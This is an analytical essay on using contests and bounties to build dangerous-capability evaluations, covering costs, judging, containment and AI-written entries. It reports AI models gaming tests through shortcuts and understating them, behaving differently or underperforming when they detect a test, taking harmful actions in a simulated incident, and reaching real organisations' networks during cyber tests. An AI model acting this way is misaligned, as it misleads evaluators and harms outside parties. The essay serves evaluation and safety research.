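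A model may reach the right answer by breaking the rules, for example by finding the solution instead of working it out. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried this at least sometimes in its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 9 to 14 per cent for four of the models, over 475 runs each. At 12 per cent, about five runs in 40 would include an attempt. If all five worked and nobody noticed, the score could be up to 12 points too high, which is more than the gap between models A and B.

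METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated such runs. The first and last rows below come from METR (2026), and the middle one comes from R&D World.

| Treatment of runs with shortcuts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

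METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It normally counts shortcuts as failures, which is sensible for measuring honest work. But this can underestimate ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. A shortcut may also show a skill that the evaluator should worry about.

Asking a model is an unreliable way to find the shortcuts it takes. The models in AISI's study described their own attempts at shortcuts as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention them in their written reasoning. AISI uses a second model to search the records and has people read them too, and it treats the resulting counts as minimums. Before accepting an entry, judges could also ask a specialist to spend a day trying to score points without doing the task. The entrant can then close those shortcuts before the evaluation goes into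 use.

### Models that notice the test

A model that detects a test may behave differently than it would in real use. It might deliberately do badly on a test of ability. In a test of conduct, it might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it treats the scenario as fake.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it built a simulation of its most serious incident. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about inferring from the lower rate how they would behave on real systems.

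A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. To check for this, judges can make small changes to a scenario, such as removing an obviously invented company name, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They can also count how often the model mentions being tested, although it may recognise a test without mentioning it. No check on the entry alone can fully solve this problem, which affects tests of conduct more than tests in which the model only has to find a hidden piece of text.

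### Hazardous content and containment

A direct test of whether a model can help cause mass harm would be dangerous. AISI uses safer substitute tasks and works with specialists to check that these tasks require the same skills. Black and colleagues likewise told entrants to simulate unsafe activities, or to test only some of the steps. Each substitution makes the test less like the real activity, so the entrant has to explain why the remaining tasks still matter. To assess that explanation, judges may need sensitive knowledge that the sponsor can't publish, which would make their decision harder for outsiders to check.

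An invented cyber exercise can affect real organisations. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that an outside company's test environments had internet access that neither company knew about. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. On reaching real organisations' computers, the models mostly treated them as part of the exercise. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 past runs, and in August it found a fourth, dating from January. By July it had managed to contact two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

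OpenAI also disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries when two outside testers evaluated them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents acting against real people and organisations in a test where AISI had deliberately allowed internet access.

These cases matter for contests because an entrant is also an outsider who builds an environment in which someone else will run a powerful model. The first three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs, so a judge can't rely on a few hundred trial runs to reveal a leak. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what it now asks of outside testers who use its unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards:

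- The test runs in an isolated environment with no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- The model first looks for ways out of the environment, under close supervision.
- Testers confirm that each task has a permitted solution.
- The instructions say which systems the model may touch, and forbid internet use instead of merely claiming that there is no connection.
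- A monitor watches the run and stops it if the model goes outside those limits.

Checking that a task is solvable protects people outside the test as well as the score. In one AISI test that was accidentally impossible, a model tried so persistently to get around the problem that it set off a security alert. Isolating a test from the internet can make it less realistic, since real attackers use the internet, but judges should normally accept this when they don't yet know the entrant's work.

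### How far do expert judges agree?

Even after these checks, people have to decide whether the tested ability matters and whether one entry is better than another. TASTE provides some evidence on how consistently experts make such decisions. Baig and colleagues had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals, four researchers to each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the scores of researchers outside that discussion.

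| Preferences included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Before discussion, all | 53% |
| After discussion, all | 49% |
| Before discussion, strong confidence only | 59% |
| After discussion, strong confidence only | 68% |
| The 92 pairs in the final test | 77% |

Two people guessing at random would agree half the time. Discussion alone did not raise agreement above that rate. Agreement rose only among preferences that researchers held strongly after discussion, fewer than a fifth of the total. The final 77 per cent is an estimate for pairs of proposals that Baig and colleagues selected because one researcher was confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale, so there is no reason to expect the same agreement across all the entries to a contest.

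Some of the disagreement between researchers is avoidable. In 17 per cent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one did not know about relevant earlier work. But in 23 per cent the researchers had different expectations about how AI or a technique would behave, and in another 21 per cent they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Clearer criteria might reduce the disagreement over weighting.

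Adding judges would improve a panel's accuracy only slowly. Suppose one of two entries is better and judges make independent mistakes. An agreement rate of 53 per cent would then mean that each judge picks the better entry about 62 per cent of the time. A majority of three judges would be right 68 per cent of the time, and a majority of five 72 per cent. Reaching 85 per cent would take about 17 judges.

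Judges of evaluations should do better than this, because they can run an entry and look at the results, whereas TASTE's researchers saw only written plans. They also don't have to rank every entry. A panel can probably recognise a clearly poor entry, even if its choice between fourth and fifth place is close to random.

AI models are not yet a good substitute for the panel. The best result on TASTE was Claude Fable 5's 60 per cent, and several models that lead on other tests scored near chance. Reversing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models with low scores may be bad at judging research, or the ten researchers' preferences may be a poor guide to quality. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is also uncertain by about 10 points either way.

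## How should a contest for dangerous-capability evaluations be designed?

Checking entries this thoroughly takes skilled people and a lot of money, so an organisation that wants a new evaluation should first ask whether to hold a contest. It could instead give researchers a grant, hire a specialist company or have its own staff write the tests.

| Situation | Contest or bounty | Grant | Contract | Own staff |
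|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator can describe a good test but doesn't know who could write it | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Nobody yet knows what to test | Poor | Good | Fair | Good |
| The test includes hazardous material | Poor | Fair | Good | Good |
| Tasks will need repair and replacement for years | Poor | Poor | Good | Good |

These ratings are rough. A contest is most useful for finding people. For example, a hospital's network engineer may have an excellent idea for a hacking task but would never apply for a research grant. A grant is better when the goal is unclear, because a researcher can change direction halfway through, while changing a contest's rules at that point will anger the entrants. AISI's Challenge Fund offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on open research questions.

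Delaney (2026), in *AI safety prizes*, considers public prizes a poor fit for sensitive areas. To write a good test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, entrants would have to think hard about what makes such a weapon difficult to build. Giving that work to a few vetted specialists is safer. Contests on any subject also handle maintenance poorly, because winners have no obligations to the sponsor after the award.

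AISI has used a contract as well as a bounty. Its parent department, DSIT, signed the contract on 1 July 2025, three and a half months after the bounty's last deadline, according to the official notice, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). Eighteen organisations bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized, and Rethink Priorities UK won. DSIT weighted quality at 70 per cent and price at 20 per cent. The contract was worth £5 million, twice the initial estimate, and the notice gives no reason for the increase.

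The contract's £5 million would buy 333 tests at £15,000 each, the top of the bounty's usual range, but the prices aren't comparable because the contract also covers research and the notice doesn't list what the winner must deliver. Bidders competed by submitting proposals, not working tests as they would in a contest, so AISI took more risk by choosing a supplier before seeing its work. In return, it got an organisation it could ask for repairs and changes.

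An evaluator can also run a bounty first and contract for work later. METR told people who submitted good tasks that it might fast-track them for a job, and it later moved from its bounty to contract work. An evaluator that doesn't know whom to hire could plan this sequence from the start.

### A worked example, starting with the decision

Hacking tasks are a reasonable subject for a contest, because the necessary skills are spread across many companies and an evaluator can use every good task it gets. Evaluators also need more hard tasks. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, 38 of its hardest software tasks were not enough to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR said it would have to develop more.

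Suppose an AI developer has promised extra safeguards once its models can break into a company's network without human help, and an independent evaluator has to advise whether a new model can. Before announcing a contest for new tests, the evaluator should name the person who will run them and write down what it would advise after a low, a middling and a high score. If the advice would be the same in all three cases, the benefit *B* is zero and the evaluator should not run the contest.

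The evaluator then promises to run every accepted task on the next model it tests. Like NIST's promise to standardise a winner, this promise covers only entries that pass the checks.

Evidence moderately supports naming an organization that will use the contest's results. METR said it would use the tasks from its bounty and did, and NASA's experience with challenge owners also suggests that naming an adopter helps. But several evaluators adopted Cybench although SafeBench had named no adopter, so a good public test can sometimes be adopted without one.

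Next, the evaluator publishes a specification. METR's *Specification* is a useful model. It covers how to set up the task, what the agent can use, the instructions it receives, the steps it must take, how long the task would take a person, and whether a computer or a person does the scoring. The evaluator should add anything that would be hard to change later, such as the software, the maximum cost of a run and the licence.

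Delaney warns that people will exploit badly written criteria when a prize is large. For example, if a contest pays for each hour a task would take a professional, entrants have a reason to add tedious steps. METR therefore didn't count time spent waiting for a computer and could pay less for repeated steps.

The evidence is fairly strong that a detailed specification reduces the work of integration. METR had to do extensive checking when it moved tasks between software systems, and outsiders struggled to run the AI Cyber Challenge systems after the contest's cloud environment closed. It is less certain that a specification leads to adoption, since AISI also published one and has not disclosed whether it uses the results.

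### From outline to accepted task

Entrants begin with a two-page outline. The evaluator picks the 20 most promising from, say, 100, and pays each of those entrants $1,500 to write a full design. If an outline takes six hours, a design 15 and building 80, the contest uses 2,500 hours of entrants' time when all 20 go on to build, compared with 8,000 if all 100 were asked for finished work.

The evidence for paying at this stage is only indirect. METR's *Bounty* invited ideas, specifications and tested tasks separately. AISI also had a separate design stage, but paid nothing for it. DARPA paid its AI Cyber Challenge finalists in advance, which kept teams together. Delaney argues that some capable people are too poor or too cautious to work for a chance of a prize, and recommends combining prizes with advance funding.

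During the build stage, each team gets $2,500 for computing and regular feedback from the evaluator's engineers. AISI also offered to introduce applicants who had similar ideas, which makes two teams less likely to build the same thing.

In 2022, OpenAI ran a contest without this kind of feedback, asking the public for examples of bad answers from ChatGPT. It received 1,500 entries and gave 20 people $500 each in credits, according to a 2023 report on AI safety bounties by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. One researcher thought that none of the entries had taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable, and mainly blamed the contest's design. This is only one person's opinion of a different kind of contest, so it is weak evidence for giving feedback, but feedback takes little effort to provide and most engineers would want it.

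The evaluator then tests each finished task before accepting it. Among other things, it checks that someone can solve the task, looks for shortcuts, checks that the task is isolated from the internet, and runs it on models that entrants could not try. It pays for every task that passes and doesn't rank them. METR paid the full rate only for parts of a task with evidence that they worked, which gives entrants a reason to test their own work first.

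Acceptance tests have the strongest support of any step in this design. Professional evaluators have found impossible tasks, grading errors and unexpected internet connections in their own tests, so organizers of an open contest should expect at least as many faults in the entries.

### Release, final payment and upkeep

The evaluator shares most of the accepted tasks only with other evaluators it trusts, and entrants must also keep them confidential. METR's *Introduction* to its bounty told people to avoid AI assistants whose makers might train on the conversations. Few programmers now work without an AI assistant, so the evaluator might have to provide one on terms that rule out training. The evidence on restricted release is mixed, since secrecy helps keep scores valid but Cybench spread partly because anyone could use it.

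The evaluator holds back a quarter of the payment for each task until it has run the task on a new model, which gives the entrant a reason to help with installation. For an eight-hour task at $300 an hour, the evaluator would hold back $600 of the $2,400 payment. If it hasn't run the task within six months, it pays the $600 anyway, unless a problem with the task prevented the run. Otherwise entrants would lose money because of the evaluator's delays, and the evaluator could save money by not using what it had bought. The evidence for holding back payment is weak. The Environmental Protection Agency also delayed part of its air-quality prizes, but one contest isn't enough to establish whether the delay affected the outcome.

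Finally, the evaluator needs a maintenance budget from the start. Both Cybench's tasks and those in METR's suite stopped being useful within two years, which is strong evidence that tasks will need replacing, but there is much less evidence about who should write the new ones. A contract with the best few entrants seems sensible, because they already know the software and the evaluator knows their work.

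### What would it cost?

The budget below is for 50 tasks that take a professional eight hours on average. The evaluator times three people on each task, which takes 50 × 3 × 8 = 1,200 hours, and pays them $100 an hour. METR had to discard more than a third of its timed attempts, so the budget includes another 600 hours for attempts that produce no usable time. Reviewers earn $150 an hour.

| Item | First year | Each later year, replacing 20 tasks |
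|---|---|---|
| Payments for tasks at $300 an hour | $120,000 | $48,000 |
| Usable human timings | $120,000 | $48,000 |
| Attempts with no usable time | $60,000 | $24,000 |
| Payments for 20 designs | $30,000 | None |
| Computing for builders | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Review, 900 hours and then 300 | $135,000 | $45,000 |
| Security and isolated computers | $65,000 | $25,000 |
| Total | $580,000 | $210,000 |

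Task payments make up only about a fifth of the first year's cost. The evaluator would spend $1 million over three years, so a sponsor that raised $120,000 and announced a contest would soon run short of money.

Some of these figures may be too low. A builder with an average share of the accepted tasks would earn $7,500, including the design payment, for about 100 hours' work. That is about $75 an hour, whereas AISI offered £100 to £200. Krier and Wang report in *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* that one test of AI agents took 3,000 hours of work, worth nearly $1 million, or more than $300 an hour. At that rate, the timings and review in the first year would cost about $900,000 instead of $315,000. Krier and Wang suggest budgeting $5 million per evaluation, but for large public projects, such as predicting the results of clinical trials.

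The bigger problem is that eight-hour tasks are now too easy for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that METR's suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Stronger models have appeared since. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR has responded partly by adding much longer tasks.

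If the 50 tasks took people 40 hours on average, the first year would cost $1.78 million. Buying 40 tasks averaging eight hours and ten averaging 40 hours would cost $820,000. Even a few long tasks can make an estimate considerably less uncertain. When METR increased its tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit of its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central figure to 2.3 times, though it had also added shorter tasks. The evaluator could also save money by timing only a sample of the long tasks, but it would then be less certain how long the rest take.

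### Should the tests be public?

Outsiders can find mistakes in a public test, and other evaluators can adopt it without asking permission. The main argument against publishing a test is that developers can train for it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had published a description of each HCAST task, and that many tasks in one important range came from hacking contests. A developer could therefore raise its model's time horizon by training it on hacking contests, without seeing METR's tasks.

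The post offers no proof that any developer did so. A model trained this way would really be better at hacking, but its time horizon would be a worse guide to its other abilities. With a dangerous-capability evaluation, a developer that wants to avoid costly safeguards may instead be tempted to lower its model's score. It could train the model to refuse or fail tasks like those in the description.

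An evaluator can release its software while keeping its tasks private. In June, AISI announced that it was releasing parts of the research software behind its evaluations. The evaluator in the example could go further and publish the 20 tasks it retires each year, with the scores. Outsiders could then judge the quality of its tests, though about a year late, and the evaluator would lose little because those tasks would no longer be useful.

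### Who should pay?

A developer could adopt a test faster than anyone else because it has money, engineers and early access to its own models, but it also has an interest in the result. Rethink Priorities argues that because safety is a public good, no single company gets most of the benefit of a bounty programme. It prefers a programme in which an independent body decides which abilities count as dangerous and pays people who show that a model has them. OpenAI had not published the entries to its 2022 contest when Rethink Priorities' report came out.

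Delaney suggests that staff of AI companies could fund a prize if its criteria were clear and independent judges ran it. That seems a fair compromise for evaluations too, provided that the developer doesn't see the private tasks. The evaluator still wouldn't be fully independent. METR's conclusions about Claude Mythos 5 rested partly on information from Anthropic, and an evaluator that loses access to new models can't test them.

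### One large prize or many small payments?

In a reply to Delaney, forum member Austin argues that people who like prizes overrate "a big pot of money" and underrate finding entrants, making it easy to enter and responding quickly. Austin's example is a popular blog's book-review contest, which found good writers, while the funder Open Philanthropy's much better-paid essay prizes produced less impressive work. Another member, Chris Leong, answers that money can help a new prize become prestigious. Both are probably right, but prestige takes years to build, and an evaluation may last less than two years.

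Rethink Priorities favours large rewards of up to $1 million when the criteria are precise, because large rewards attract the most talented people. It also found that ordinary bug bounties draw roughly one participant for every $50 of prize money, so $120,000 would bring in about 2,400 people at that rate. Far fewer could build a good hacking task, but even 240 would be more than enough for the evaluator's staff.

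For a collection of tasks, many small payments make more sense than one large prize. The evaluator wants every good task, and 20 competent builders would each rather have a likely $6,000 than a one-in-20 chance of $120,000. METR's bonus of up to 50 per cent for unusual, relevant and easily run tasks is a good way to reward quality. A large prize would suit a single hard problem, such as a reliable way to detect a model that deliberately fails its tests.

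### Do prizes suit safety research at all?

Delaney thinks prizes work when nobody can predict the winner, solutions are easy to verify and publicity helps. By these standards, Delaney is hopeful about prizes for hardware that verifies how data centres use their computers, pessimistic about writing detailed criteria for AI alignment, and dismissive of prizes for policy work.

Dangerous-capability evaluations are only partly suited to a contest. It is hard to predict who will write a good one, which favours a contest. An evaluator can verify that a task works, but it is harder to verify that success on the task means danger in the real world. Publicity attracts entrants but makes it harder to keep tasks secret. Delaney also worries that competitors will hide useful results from one another and duplicate work. That matters less when the evaluator pays for every good task, because entrants can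 then win without others losing.

Delaney adds that funders whose investments are growing quickly should prefer to pay later, which might more than double the value of their money. A commenter on the original post of *AI safety prizes* replies that this works only if the funder expects higher returns than the entrants do. If everybody's money doubles in a year, an entrant will want £2 million next year instead of £1 million today. Another objection, specific to evaluations, is that a test that arrives a year late may already be too easy.

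Another comment proposes a $1 billion fund in which ten juries would judge each year's work, one in each of the following ten years. That is far too slow for most evaluations, but a small version could help with the hardest question about them, which is whether they predict what models do in real attacks. Two years after the contest, the evaluator could give $20,000 to whoever wrote the tasks that predicted this best. By then it would know much more than any judge could have known when the original prizes were awarded.

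Safety is a more serious objection. Rethink Priorities supported trials of bounties but was unsure whether they would still do more good than harm as models became more capable, since participants might cause accidents or spread dangerous knowledge. It recommended reviewing the risk every year and stopping the bounties if necessary. Its report is mainly about people who try to make models misbehave, but similar risks arise in a contest to build evaluations, because anyone building a hacking task has to try it on a strong model. Models attacked real organisations during tests this year, so it would be sensible to let entrants run powerful models only inside the evaluator's own isolated environment.

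### Would a law create adopters?

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. A law that required outsiders to do the testing would increase the number of organisations that need good evaluations, and these organisations could share the cost of upkeep. If upkeep cost $210,000 a year, one evaluator that tests six models would pay $35,000 per model, while five such evaluators sharing the tasks would pay $7,000 per model.

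US agencies had to use AES, but a law requiring developers to test their models would not necessarily require any particular evaluation. If it required only some outside test, and developers could choose and pay the tester, testers might compete by being cheap and lenient. A law that named a specific evaluation might still require it long after every new model had passed it. A regulator could avoid both problems by keeping a list of approved evaluations and removing those that no longer distinguish between models.

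Krier and Wang propose a milder scheme for the United States, in which a government office would commission evaluations, leave outside experts to build and maintain them, and endorse the results. One sign of success would be that leading AI companies use the evaluations. Endorsement might persuade some companies to do so, but probably not those with the most to lose from a bad score. A sponsor planning a contest now would do better to sign up one evaluator than to wait for either kind of scheme.

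### Entries written by AI

The software project curl began paying outsiders for reports of security flaws in 2019. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) and earlier posts by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, say the bounty found 87 real flaws and paid out more than $100,000. At first over 15 per cent of reports were correct, but the share fell below 5 per cent in 2025 as people sent in plausible but bogus reports written by AI.

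Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Open source security in spite of AI* that Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts. The project ended the bounty in January 2026.

By April the nonsense reports had stopped. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that about 15 or 16 per cent of reports were correct again, although nearly all reporters now used AI. Ending the payments may have helped, but AI tools were also improving. The number of reports had doubled, and by May the team was getting more than one a day and struggling to keep up with the good ones.

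A contest for evaluations would probably be in the earlier, worse phase. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. But models can write a convincing two-page outline in seconds. Reviewing 1,000 of these at an hour each would cost $150,000, more than the payments for all 50 tasks.

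A ban on AI use would be impossible to enforce and would exclude good engineers who use it. The evaluator could instead limit each person to two outlines, spend ten minutes reading each outline, and hold a short video call about each of the best 40 before choosing 20. At ten minutes each, reading 1,000 outlines would cost $25,000. Stenberg rejected charging people to submit reports because international payments are a nuisance and a fee would put off some honest reporters. A refundable deposit might be more practical at the build stage, because the evaluator already has to pay each team then, but the calls should have removed most of the nonsense by that point.

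Models may soon write good evaluations, and there would then be too few people to check them. Bug bounties already have a similar problem. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* describes a fund that had spent 80 per cent of its payouts on finding flaws and 20 per cent on fixing them. The fund stopped taking submissions this spring because AI was making flaws so much easier to find. An evaluator in the same position should pay less for new tasks and more for timing people on the tasks, searching for shortcuts, and gathering evidence that the scores predict real harm.
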